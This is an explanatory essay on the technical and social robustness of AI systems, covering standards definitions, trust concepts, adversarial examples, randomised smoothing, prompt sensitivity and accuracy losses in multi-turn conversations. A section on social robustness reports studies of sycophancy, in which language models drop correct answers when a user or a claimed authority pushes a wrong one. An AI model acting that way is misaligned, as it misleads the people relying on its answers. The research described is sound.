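# Technical and social robustness of AI systems, and why the social side has been studied less than computational trust

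## Where the distinction comes from

In work on artificial intelligence, robustness is a system's ability to keep a stated property within stated limits under a stated set of disturbances. A disturbance is any change in input, data, user, task or setting that could make the system fail. Most engineering work deals with technical robustness, which concerns a system's outputs. An example is whether an image classifier stays accurate when the images get noisier. Social robustness concerns the results people get from a system across different users, uses and settings. The literature has no agreed definition of social robustness, so this is a working one.

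A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows how much technical and social robustness can differ. A company trains a model to flag pneumonia on chest X-rays, and on test images it flags 92 of every 100 true cases. A city hospital pilots the model. Its radiologists help choose the alarm threshold, and 88 of every 100 patients with pneumonia start treatment the same day. A district hospital then buys the same model. Its older X-ray machine produces grainier images, but the model still flags 90 of every 100 cases. However, only 61 of every 100 patients with pneumonia start treatment the same day. The night staff have had so many false alarms that they click past the real ones, and some doctors find a score of 0.4 reassuring, although the alarm threshold is 0.3.

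An engineer who compares 92 with 90 will call the model robust, while the district hospital's director, who compares 88 with 61, will not. Both have their arithmetic right, but they mean different things by "robust".

### A relation with four slots

In ordinary speech "robust" describes one thing, such as a coffee machine. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that for machine learning this is too little to work with, and they define robustness as a relation. Something has to stay stable (they call it the target) while something else changes (the modifier). Only some changes count (the domain), and the target may move a little (the tolerance). In slightly simplified notation, the target T is robust if

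d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D

Here M is the modifier, D the domain and α the tolerance. The expression do(M = m), from the literature on causality, means setting M to the value m by intervention, and d measures how far the target moves as a result. The condition is strict because it must hold "for every" m. If the hospital tolerates a drop of five points, a model that drops six points on one type of scanner fails, however well it does on all the others.

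To tell technical from social robustness, the same idea can be split into four questions: which system, which property, which disturbances, and how much loss is tolerable. The first question is added here because Freiesleben and Grote leave it implicit in the choice of target. It matters because "the system" can mean a file of model weights or a sociotechnical system, which includes the model, the staff, the screen layout and the rules about who answers an alarm.

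In the constructed case, the engineer takes the model as the system, the share of true cases flagged as the property, a change of X-ray machine as the disturbance, and five points as the largest acceptable loss. The loss is two points, so the model passes. The director keeps the five-point limit, but takes the system to be the model as used by the hospital's staff and the property to be the share of patients treated the same day, and includes new users and a different shift pattern among the disturbances. The loss is then 27 points. Some of that may be due to the hospital itself, for example a slow pharmacy, so a real study would also need the treatment rate from before the model arrived. Freiesleben and Grote place their targets inside the machine-learning pipeline, which runs from the framing of the task to deployment, so using a treatment rate extends their scheme further than they take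 it, although the form of the definition stays the same.

Whether a robustness question is technical or social depends mainly on the property being tested, not on whether people are involved. Freiesleben and Grote imagine a hospital that uses a COVID-19 model to help decide which patients get priority. Patients who distrust algorithms stay away, so the model ends up working on a population it was not trained for. Human behaviour is the disturbance, but if the property being tested is the model's accuracy, the question is still one of technical robustness. A physical disturbance can likewise raise a social question. In a field study in Thailand that they cite, a model that had matched certified ophthalmologists at diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, could not grade many of the images because the clinics' lighting was poor. Researchers could test how that lighting affects the share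 of gradable images, which is a technical property, or the share of patients who get a correct referral, which is a social one. Moving from a technical property to a social one usually also means defining the system more broadly.

Choosing which property should be robust is a judgement about people, even when the property is technical. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) separate "robustness of what" from "robustness to what" in *Lost in Vagueness*, and they compare two video systems. A filter that selects safe videos for children should reject some harmless clips rather than let a harmful one through. A shop that uses video to catch most thieves may accept false alarms. The two operators would therefore protect different measures of accuracy, and a system that is robust for one need not be robust for the other. Setting the tolerance involves the same kind of judgement. Freiesleben and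 Grote expect a much tighter limit for a clinical model than for one that filters out e-mails from fraudulent academic publishers.

### What the standards bodies put in the slots

The older engineering sense of robustness did not involve users. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, part of a reference work for systems engineers, gives a 2010 definition from the international standards bodies: the degree to which a system can "function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions".

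*Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), a joint publication of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), defines robustness as the "ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance under ...". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses nearly the same words in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its risk management framework, but with "a variety of circumstances" in place of "any circumstances". NIST, which is now revising the framework, took its wording from a 2022 ISO/IEC vocabulary. ISO/IEC's draft of a later part of the neural-network series uses a narrower term, stability.

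| Definition | Which system | Which property | Which disturbances | How much loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, robustness | An AI system; the document deals with neural networks | Level of performance | Any circumstances; in practice mainly changes in input data | No figure; testers set criteria case by case |
| NIST, robustness | A system in its context of use | Level of performance, and harm to people in unexpected settings | A variety of circumstances, including uses nobody planned | No figure; as little harm as possible |
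| ISO/IEC draft, stability | An AI system | The output itself | Specified perturbations of the input | None |

No useful system could be robust under "any circumstances" if the phrase is taken literally. Freiesleben and Grote point out that a target rarely stays stable under every possible change, and that if it did, the thing being changed would have no influence on it. ISO/IEC in effect concede this in the body of the document. Their procedure begins with a statement of robustness goals, in which the testers name the targets and choose metrics and decision criteria, and "relevant stakeholders" may have to approve those criteria. The testers thus fill in what the definition leaves open for each project.

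"Performance" is also ambiguous. In software engineering it typically means speed, and arc42, a reference site on software quality, quotes another ISO standard that avoids the problem by using "functional correctness" instead. Neither word rules out a social reading, since one could call it poor performance when patients go untreated. The ISO/IEC definition leans towards the technical side because it refers to a system. In BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the British edition of the ISO/IEC vocabulary, an AI system is an "engineered system" that generates outputs such as forecasts, recommendations or decisions. The nurse who reads the recommendation is not part of that system. The 2021 document lists field trials among its methods and describes them as trials in real situations, including the "process of usage".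 A tester could therefore use a field trial to observe the nurse, though the definition gives no reason to do so.

NIST goes further, adding that a robust system should also minimise potential harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. This makes harm part of robustness, and harm to people cannot be determined from a model's outputs alone. NIST also describes all the characteristics of trustworthy AI as attributes of sociotechnical systems. But it gives no measure of this added property and sets no limit on it, whereas for accuracy it names false positive and false negative rates. A developer who follows the framework knows fairly well how to test the 92 and the 90, but has little help with the 88 and the 61.

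### The European guidelines of 2019

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* address technical and social robustness together. The Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose members came from industry and academia, presented the guidelines on 8 April 2019, after a first draft had drawn more than 500 comments. According to the group, trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust. It should be robust "both from a technical and social perspective", the group writes, because "even with good intentions, AI systems can cause unintentional harm" (quoted in The IT Law Wiki).

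The reason explains why robustness stands apart from law and ethics. In the constructed case, the vendor broke no law and meant well, and patients still went without treatment. The reason also gives some support to the word "social", because the harm came through what the staff did, and a check of the model's outputs would have missed it. However, this is a generous reading of half a sentence, and the Commission's own summary of the guidelines is different. In that summary, AI should be robust "from a technical perspective while taking into account its social environment", which makes the social side the surroundings in which technical robustness has to hold.

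The group's list of seven requirements also emphasises the technical side. One requirement is called "Technical Robustness and safety", but none is called social robustness. Under the technical heading, the summary lists resilience, security, a fall-back plan, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility, and describes this as "the only way" to minimise and prevent unintentional harm, even though such harm was the group's reason for asking for a social perspective. The list does cover many social concerns under human oversight, fairness and societal well-being. However, while the summary requires systems to be fair and to benefit society, it does not require those benefits to persist when the users or setting change.

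Readers have since interpreted the phrase differently. Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree (2022), in *Legal Provocations for HCI*, understand the group to mean that a system must be both well engineered and fit for purpose in the context where it will operate. Tamponi and colleagues, introducing the EU's AI Act, summarise the same requirement as "technically robust", leaving out the social part.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

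*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) repeats a definition of trust as the belief that an agent will help someone reach a goal "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Uncertainty and vulnerability are essential to this definition, because a doctor who could check every output instantly and without effort would have no need to trust the system. In *Challenges and Trends in User Trust Discourse in AI*, Sousa, Cravino and Martins (2023) describe trust as a will to be vulnerable rather than a belief, and they insist that trust, like satisfaction, is a characteristic of humans and not of machines. Combining the two definitions makes user trust a person's willingness to be vulnerable to a system's behaviour because they expect it to serve them well. Other definitions are in use, and *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust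 in AI-Enabled Systems*, which covers 23 empirical studies, recommends picking the one that suits the context instead of trying to rank them.

Trustworthiness consists of the qualities of a system, and of those who run it, that make trust in it deserved. Urquhart and colleagues quote the computer scientist Brian Randell, who calls a computer system trustworthy when "reliance can justifiably be placed on the service it delivers". People can still trust a system that does not deserve it, or leave unused one that does. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, holds that trustworthiness plausibly implies robustness. This leaves open whether robustness is ever enough, and NIST's list suggests that it isn't, since the list also includes privacy, fairness and accountability. NIST also calls trustworthiness "a social concept". Urquhart and colleagues read the 2021 proposal for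 the AI Act as equating trustworthiness with the management of risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

Reliance means acting on a system's output, whether or not one trusts it. The 2023 review of appropriate trust cites a description of reliance as "a discrete process of engaging or disengaging", which distinguishes it from a belief. For example, a nurse whose hospital orders her to follow the alarm relies on the model even if she thinks it worthless, while a doctor who thinks highly of it may be too busy to look. Yet some experimenters measure trust by counting how often people agree with a model's prediction. The review expresses doubt about how far behavioural experiments, which make up 70 per cent of the designs it covers, can serve as a proxy for trust. Philosophers draw the distinction slightly differently. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, reliance concerns the grounds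 for believing that an output is scientifically valid, and trust also requires a moral "extra factor".

Computational trust is a technique in which software represents and calculates trust, usually so that one agent, often a program, can decide whether to depend on another. The calculation does not require anyone to feel or risk anything. Sousa and colleagues date the research to about 2000 and say it aims to establish a party's reputation and credibility automatically.

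### The claim

Sousa and colleagues come close to the claim tested here, that the social robustness of AI has been studied less than computational trust. They write that most trust studies take "a narrow and simplified view", focusing on data-driven computational mechanisms that rate a system or a person as reliable, and they call user trust "an underexplored topic". However, their subject is user trust, not social robustness, and part of their evidence is too weak for the conclusion they draw from it. They report that of the 23 studies in the review of user trust, seven define trust explicitly, eight conceptualise it and nine do neither, although these counts add up to 24. Missing definitions show that the research is imprecise, but there could still be a lot of it. Ueno, Sawa and colleagues (2022), in *Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, likewise complain of work that is "under-theorized and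 under-reported", but this criticism concerns the quality of the research and doesn't support a claim about its quantity.

However, Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026), in *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, report that current research in their field deals mostly with human trust in robots, and they present the computational models as the neglected part. Robotics is only one field, and here, as in the work of Sousa and colleagues, human trust is not the same thing as social robustness. But given what Vinanzi and colleagues report, it is not obvious that the social side has been studied less than computational trust.

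The comparison is also uneven because social robustness is a property of a system, while computational trust is a method of calculation. It would be more consistent to compare social robustness with technical robustness, and user trust with computational trust, and the answer could differ between the two pairs. Either way, studies of the social side are harder to count. Computational trust is an established label that researchers can search for, whereas a study of doctors who click past alarms is evidence about social robustness even if it never uses the phrase.

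## Technical robustness

A model makes some errors even when nothing disturbs it, and engineers measure robustness against that baseline. They write the baseline as an expected loss:

E over (x, y) ∼ P of L(f_θ(x), y)

Here x is an input, such as a chest X-ray, and y is its correct label. P is the population that the pairs (x, y) come from, f is the model, and θ is its weights, the numbers learned in training. The loss L grows as the model's answer gets further from y, and E is the average over the population. In the simplest version, L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the expected loss is the error rate. The main disturbances affect different parts of this expression.

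### Noise, new populations and new training runs

Random corruption changes the input x. *A.I. Robustness*, a survey by Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2025) in ACM Computing Surveys, mentions the grainy noise in pictures taken in low light. A tester adds such noise to a set of test images, runs the model again and measures how far accuracy falls. The model fails if its average accuracy drops by more than the tester is willing to accept. A single misread image doesn't count as a failure, since the model misreads some clean images too. Because the tester has a clean and a noisy version of each image, there is little doubt that the noise caused the drop.

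Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine, which changes how the images look. A model can also cause the shift. A film recommender influences what its users like, and their new tastes then become its input. Testers compare accuracy on the old and new data, and count too large a drop as a failure. But in the hospital example the two sets contain different patients, so a drop may only mean that the new cases are harder. Developers often can't make the comparison because contracts or privacy rules keep them from seeing data from the place of use. Tocchetti and colleagues cite a result that can help these developers choose between models. Across many models and shifts, accuracy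 on new data correlates strongly with accuracy on the old. However, the result doesn't show how much accuracy a model will lose at a particular hospital.

A method that helps under one kind of shift can do harm under another. Burns and Steinhardt (2021), as summarised in the survey, found that adjusting a network's internal signals so that their mean and variance match across two datasets can lower accuracy when the shift leaves the local statistics of the images unchanged.

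Training a model twice with the same data and code produces different parameters if the two runs start from different random weights and see the examples in a different order. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring deep learning performance*, ran 186 experiments with image classifiers and forecasting models, repeating each one 100 times with only the random seed changed. For one image classifier, ResNet20, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst runs fell from 11.04 percentage points after 10 passes through the training data to 1.18 after 200, when average accuracy was 91.19 per cent. Image classifiers with better average performance did not reliably vary less between runs. There was a moderate tendency for forecasting models with better averages to vary less, but forecasting models also had more runs that fell far behind the rest, 2.83 per hundred compared with 1.0 for image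 classifiers.

There is no agreed limit on how much a model's results can vary before it fails this test. Coakley and Gundersen count outliers, meaning runs that lie unusually far from the middle half of the results, and they treat bad outliers as a serious risk. But outliers are defined relative to the other runs, so the actual differences can be small. The forecasting model NLinear had the most bad outliers, yet on one dataset its 100 longest-trained runs differed by at most 0.0008 in average error, compared with an error of about 0.39. An outlier among those runs seems unlikely to harm anyone.

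Averages can also hide instability. In earlier work, differences in hardware and software alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9 per cent, but accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4 per cent. If that class were a rare disease, the overall figure would barely reflect the change. Variation between runs also makes published comparisons less reliable. Reimers and Gurevych reran two systems for recognising names in text, with published scores of 90.94 and 91.21, and the system with the lower published score did better across many random seeds.

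### The worst case

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Like noise, it disturbs x, but an average over random changes is the wrong measure because an attacker doesn't choose at random. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 permitted changes to an X-ray leave the model's answer correct. A test with random changes will find an error rate of 0.1 per cent on that image, while an attacker who finds the remaining change can make the model fail every time. Researchers therefore use the worst-case loss:

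E over (x, y) ∼ P of [ max over δ ∈ S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The symbol δ is a change added to the input, and S is the set of changes the tester allows. For each input, "max" gives the highest loss L that any allowed change can cause, and E averages these losses over all inputs. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the share of inputs for which at least one allowed change produces a wrong answer.

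S usually contains every change up to a certain size, and Tocchetti and colleagues list three common ways to measure size. The L0 distance counts the pixels that differ, the L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, and the L∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel. The choice matters because a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels a lot, is small in L0 but large in L∞, while a faint haze over the whole picture is large in L0 but small in L∞.

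For any single input, the "max" is as strict as Freiesleben and Grote's definition. The E outside the brackets is more lenient because it averages over people, so a model could fail every patient with some rare condition and still have a low average worst-case loss. This is a practical concern. The survey cites Xu and colleagues, who found that training against attacks tended to create severe differences in accuracy and robustness between groups of data.

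Such training, called adversarial training, looks for the weights θ that minimise the worst-case loss. A computer can't try every δ in S, so the procedure searches S for changes that raise the loss on a batch of examples, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those changed examples. It has to repeat the search after each adjustment because the most damaging changes for the old weights may be harmless to the new ones. Tocchetti and colleagues call adversarial training the de facto standard for building robust models, but they also report that several studies found a significant trade-off, in which gains in robustness reduced accuracy. The search can also miss the worst change, so a good score shows only that the attacks tried so far have failed.

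### A certificate, worked through

Randomised smoothing replaces the search with a proof. Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from an ordinary classifier f and build a second one, g, on top of it. To classify an image, g adds random noise to many copies of it, lets f classify each copy, and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability that f gives the top answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then g's answer stays the same for every change whose L2 length is below

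R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28.

Suppose an X-ray has pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and σ is 0.5. If f classifies 90 per cent of the noisy copies as "pneumonia" and the other 10 per cent as "no pneumonia", the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

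The proof works because the cloud of noisy copies moves with the image, and for a small move the old and new clouds largely overlap. Cohen and colleagues work out the least favourable classifier that gives "pneumonia" 90 per cent of the votes on the original image. When the image moves by a distance ‖δ‖, that classifier's vote for pneumonia falls to Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/σ). The vote is about 75 per cent at a distance of 0.3 and 50 per cent at 0.64, beyond which the answer could change. Since f might be this least favourable classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius from pA and pB alone.

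In practice, the tester has to estimate pA. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes the usual method, in which f classifies 100,000 noisy copies of the input and the tester computes a lower bound on pA, with a 0.1 per cent chance of issuing a false certificate. If the bound is not above one half, g abstains. If 90,000 copies get the same label, the bound is about 0.897, which lowers the radius from 0.64 to 0.63.

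The certificate covers every change shorter than the radius, including changes that no attacker has thought of yet, but it doesn't establish that the answer is right. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) treats correctness as a separate assumption. If g wrongly classifies diseased lungs as healthy, the certificate guarantees that g will still give that wrong answer after any change shorter than the radius. Each guarantee applies to a single image and only to g, so a hospital that runs f alone to save computing time has no guarantee.

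A radius of 0.64 is small. On a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, it allows every pixel to change by about 0.0029, which is less than one of the 255 steps between black and white. Alternatively, 41 pixels could change by 0.1 each. If a new X-ray machine made every pixel brighter by 0.05, which a radiologist might hardly notice, the L2 length of that change would be 0.05 × 224, or 11.2, more than 17 times the radius. The model may still work well on the brighter images, but the certificate is no evidence that it will.

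### People's part in the 2025 survey

Tocchetti and colleagues discuss about 370 papers under three themes. The first is methods for making models robust, grouped by whether they work on the training data, on the model and its training, or on the finished model. The second is robustness in particular architectures and fields, such as language and cybersecurity, and includes work where a model's fairness or explanations must stay stable, instead of its accuracy. The third is evaluation, including the trade-offs between robustness and other goals.

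The survey finds that this literature focuses heavily on computer vision and shows far more interest in synthetic attacks than in natural disturbances. It also finds that many methods rely on people without studying them. Researchers who alter sentences to fool a text model set constraints meant to keep the sentences realistic, but they have done little to check with readers whether the results look realistic. Others train models on annotators' reasons for a label, or on how unsure the annotators were, and pay little attention to the difficulties of the annotators' task. The survey found no study of the obstacles developers face when they try to make a model robust. It suggests interviewing developers and building tools that fit how they already work. It also suggests more research on models that decline to answer when they are likely to be wrong and pass the case to a person.

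These gaps mostly involve annotators, domain experts and developers, who help make or check the model. A doctor who receives the cases that a model declines comes closest to being a user. Nobody in this programme studies people like the district hospital's night staff, so researchers could fill every gap and still not know why so few patients there got same-day treatment.

### Rewording a prompt

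The survey covers papers collected in July 2022, with only a short added passage on generative models, so the evidence on language models has to come from later work. Distance between inputs is harder to define for text than for pixels. Testers mostly reword a prompt while keeping its meaning, then measure how much accuracy changes or how often the answer changes. On the strict view, any change in the answer to the same question is a failure.

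Early results on prompt sensitivity looked alarming. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews several, including Sclar and colleagues' finding that accuracy could differ by up to 76 points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that rewording prompts also changed which models performed best. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes work by Salinas and colleagues, who found that even extra white space or a polite phrase could alter a model's predictions.

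Scoring methods may account for part of this fragility. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They traced much of the apparent sensitivity to scoring methods that reject correct answers because of unexpected wording, and concluded that modern models are more robust than researchers had believed. Later averages are consistent with this conclusion. *OmniCoT* (2026), a benchmark of questions about panoramic images, compared 6,175 questions with 12,350 rewordings. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 39.72 to 40.62 per cent, and none of the six models' accuracy changed by more than 1.46 points. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models misuse what they remember about a user, included a comparison with only 50 samples, where each sample accounts for two percentage points. One failure rate fell from 36 to 34 per cent for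 Claude 4.5 Sonnet and rose from 68 to 76 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

Average accuracy can stay steady even when many individual answers change. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models sometimes get the original question right and a rewording wrong, and that in many other cases the reverse happens. If a tenth of all answers went from right to wrong and another tenth from wrong to right, accuracy would not change, yet a fifth of the answers would depend on the phrasing. The averages show that benchmark scores are fairly stable, which matters to people who compare models, but a user who asks once needs the individual answer to be stable. To measure how rewording affects individual answers, a tester also has to repeat the original wording, because a model that samples its answers at random will change some of them anyway.

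More capable models are not reliably less sensitive to wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examined reward models that score how well a recorded course of action carries out an instruction. Letting the model reason first made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to the wording of the instruction and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive. Larger models in the same family tended to be more sensitive than smaller ones. Averaging the scores over several wordings helped, much as randomised smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies. According to *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026), the mechanism behind this sensitivity is still poorly understood.

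### Long conversations

Rewording a prompt leaves all the information in one message, whereas people often supply it bit by bit. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by cutting complete instructions into pieces. In one example, a school maths problem about a boy making snowballs, the first message asks only how long it will take before he is ready, and later messages give how many he makes per hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt. Another language model plays the user and reveals at most one piece per turn. As a control, the researchers also put all the pieces into a single message.

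| Model and task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4.1, maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, software commands | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 63.9 | 62.6 | 37.4 |

Across 15 models and six tasks, scores averaged 39 per cent lower in the gradual conversations than with the original instruction. Rewording explains little of that drop, since scores in the control were 95.1 per cent of the original.

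The researchers ran every conversation ten times to see whether the models had become less able or less consistent. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16 per cent, while unreliability rose by 112 per cent, with good and bad runs of the same task about 50 points apart. The models could often still do the task, but whether they did so in a given conversation depended largely on chance. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on their own mistakes. Unreliability stayed at around 30 points even when the models' random sampling was set to its minimum. Repeating everything the user had said so far at each turn recovered only 15 to 20 per cent of the loss.

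This is a test of technical robustness, since it measures accuracy and no person took part in the conversations. Researchers disagree about how well the simulated user represents a real one. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that the simulated user is passive and never corrects a model's wrong assumption. It attributes the loss to a mismatch between what users say and how models interpret it, and rewriting the user's messages recovered much of that loss. Laban and colleagues expect losses with real users to be larger than the ones they measured, because their simulated user stays on topic and always eventually supplies everything the model needs. Their scoring was also generous, since a conversation counted as a success as soon as any attempt was right. The simulation may therefore overstate the loss in some ways and understate it in others,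 and simulations alone can't show which matters more.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) is closer to practice because it uses real patients' questions. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. But the follow-up questions differ from the opening ones and may be harder, so the length of the conversation may account for only part of the fall.

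Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test and found a loss of 33 per cent instead of 39, with some models losing only 10 to 20 per cent on Python tasks. Accuracy also falls when users change their minds. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), it dropped by up to about 30 per cent relative to a single request, and GPT-5.1 easily used up its allowance of 100 tool calls on software repairs. But *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests whether assistants still use earlier evidence properly as a conversation develops, found GPT-5 nearly stable. It handled 76 of 100 cases correctly at all three stages, while Claude 4.5 Haiku and the open models deteriorated more. The loss therefore depends heavily on the model and on what the conversation demands, and a single figure for "multi-turn accuracy"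 would mean little.

### What a narrow guarantee is worth

The case for this tradition is that its results are exact, repeatable and cumulative. In randomised smoothing, for example, other researchers had already proved guarantees with smaller radii, and Cohen and colleagues then found the largest radius that anyone can prove from the same information. The work on conversations has some of these strengths too. Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* makes its test code public, so critics can run the same test and argue about the cause of the loss. The figures of 33 and 39 per cent can also be compared, because they come from the same kind of test.

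The usual objection is that researchers choose disturbances because they can specify them mathematically. The changes a hospital needs protection against, for example, are not exactly those with an L2 length below 0.64. Tocchetti and colleagues similarly say that defences against synthetic attacks do not necessarily work in real operating conditions.

Defenders can correctly reply that a narrow guarantee still holds within its limits. The brighter X-ray machine doesn't make the certificate false. Narrow tests are also more informative when a model fails them than when it passes. If a change that no doctor can see turns "pneumonia" into "no pneumonia", the model is relying on something other than what doctors look at, which is worth knowing even if nobody ever attacks it. But a narrow result doesn't support a broad claim. A vendor could truthfully advertise a certified model as robust, and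 the buyer might think this covers the new X-ray machine, or even errors from interaction with people, which Nolte and colleagues find are addressed by the requirements of the EU's AI Act.

Researchers can also study disturbances that don't fit a simple formula. Laban and colleagues built a test that anyone can rerun from one such disturbance, people's habit of giving information in instalments. Their test does not provide a proof. Its result depends on how closely a simulated user resembles a real one, whereas the certificate for the X-ray depends on no assumptions about people.

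## Social robustness

Social robustness means that the results people get stay stable, so any test of it requires assumptions about people. Writers also use the term, or a similar one, for a system's fitness for its setting, a model's resistance to social pressure, and scientific knowledge that survives scrutiny outside the laboratory. Evidence about one of these is often poor evidence about another.

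### Four meanings

Urquhart and colleagues take social robustness in the 2019 European guidelines to mean fitness for purpose. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) develops a similar idea in more detail for autonomous robots. It defines a system's context of use as the environment it operates in and the social role people have given it there. Even after engineers have reduced a system's own faults to an acceptable level, harm can follow if the role exceeds the system's capacities. A chatbot that answers questions about parcel deliveries well may be a dangerous crisis counsellor. Judging whether a system suits its role takes a group of experts who know the legal, institutional and practical surroundings. Fitness for purpose lacks one part of a robustness claim, the disturbance, because a mismatch can exist without anything changing. For example, a system that suits one hospital can be useless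 in another.

The working definition used here is stable results for different users, uses and settings. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) comes close to this, defining a robust system as one that keeps to "specified acceptable behaviour" even if its inputs or operating conditions change in ways that matter. The word "specified" is useful because it requires an auditor to write down what counts as acceptable. However, the definition covers the system's behaviour and not its results for people, so an auditor could apply it without finding out whether a patient got treatment.

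Resistance to social pressure is the easiest of the four to measure. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with users at the expense of the truth. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) put 1,302 multiple-choice questions to 22 models, once in neutral form and once with an authority asserting a wrong answer. GPT-5 followed the authority in 4 per cent of cases, GPT-4 in 80 per cent and a small Qwen model in 94 per cent. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) applied pressure over several turns to models that had made medical diagnoses. By the third turn, GPT-4o had given up most of its initially correct diagnoses because a simulated "Chief of Medicine" objected. Larger models were not reliably more resistant, but DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, did much better than DeepSeek-V3.2.

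A model may also give a wrong answer under pressure because it lacked the knowledge to answer correctly. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) therefore describes a procedure that tests the model on each question in each language without pressure before adding a challenge, such as the claim that most people disagree.

All of these tests measure technical robustness, because they check whether the accuracy of the model's answers stays stable. A model could score well by never changing its answer, even when the user is right. Celebi and colleagues allow for this by counting "stubborn error" and "self-correction" as separate outcomes. *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents* (2026) argues more generally that a model's behaviour should stay the same when only the presentation of a situation changes, and should change when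 a relevant social fact does, such as the relationship between two people. A model that ignores the situation altogether will meet the first requirement but not the second. Stable results call for the same caution, because a specialist and a frightened parent may need quite different answers from a system to make good decisions.

The phrase "socially robust knowledge" comes from the study of science, not AI. In *Science's new social contract with society*, published in Nature, Gibbons argued that society could no longer be content with "reliable" knowledge. Knowledge now had to be socially robust, and the public had to see its production as transparent and open to participation. In *'Mode 2' Revisited*, Nowotny, Scott and Gibbons (2003) describe the change in research behind this demand, from "Mode 1" to "Mode 2". In Mode 1, scientists in universities and established disciplines set the problems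 and judged the answers. In Mode 2, research takes place where people will apply it, involves many kinds of organisation, and has to satisfy users and others as well as scientific peers. A flood map, for instance, would become more socially robust if residents who remember where the water stood tested and corrected it.

The same three authors developed the idea in a 2001 book, *Re-Thinking Science*. Weingart (2019), in *How Robust Is "Socially Robust Knowledge"?*, quotes the fullest description of it, in which social robustness is relational, has "a strongly empirical dimension", and is a process that may become stable in time. The book also asks whether knowledge is valid outside "sterile spaces" such as laboratories. Weingart complains that it never explains exactly what socially robust knowledge is, or whether the term is a description or an ideal. He also finds the authors' argument circular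 when they say that reliable knowledge must be socially robust to remain reliable. He thinks the term is popular because its vagueness creates the illusion that the conflict between expert authority and democratic control can be solved. Comparing the term with the four parts of a robustness claim partly supports him, because the description he quotes doesn't specify the tolerance, which is how much successful criticism a piece of knowledge can take before it fails.

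| Meaning | Which system | Which property | Which disturbances | How much loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness for purpose | An AI system in its setting and role | Suitability for the role | None needed | Whatever remaining risk experts accept |
| Stable results | A model with its users, their rules and their organisation | The result people get | Changes in users, uses and settings | Set for each use; five points in the hospital example |
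| Resistance to pressure | A model | Correct answers | False claims backed by authority, a majority or persistence | Usually no pass mark; testers report rates |
| Socially robust knowledge | A body of knowledge and the research behind it | Validity outside the laboratory | Challenges from people outside the discipline | None given |

From here on, "social robustness" means stable results.

### What can disturb the result

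Some disturbances reach the model through its input. A patient who types "funny feeling in my chest on the stairs" may get advice to rest, while one who types "chest pain on exertion" may be told to see a doctor. People's existing beliefs can also affect what they type. A father who is sure that his son's rash is an allergy asks which antihistamine to buy and doesn't mention the fever.

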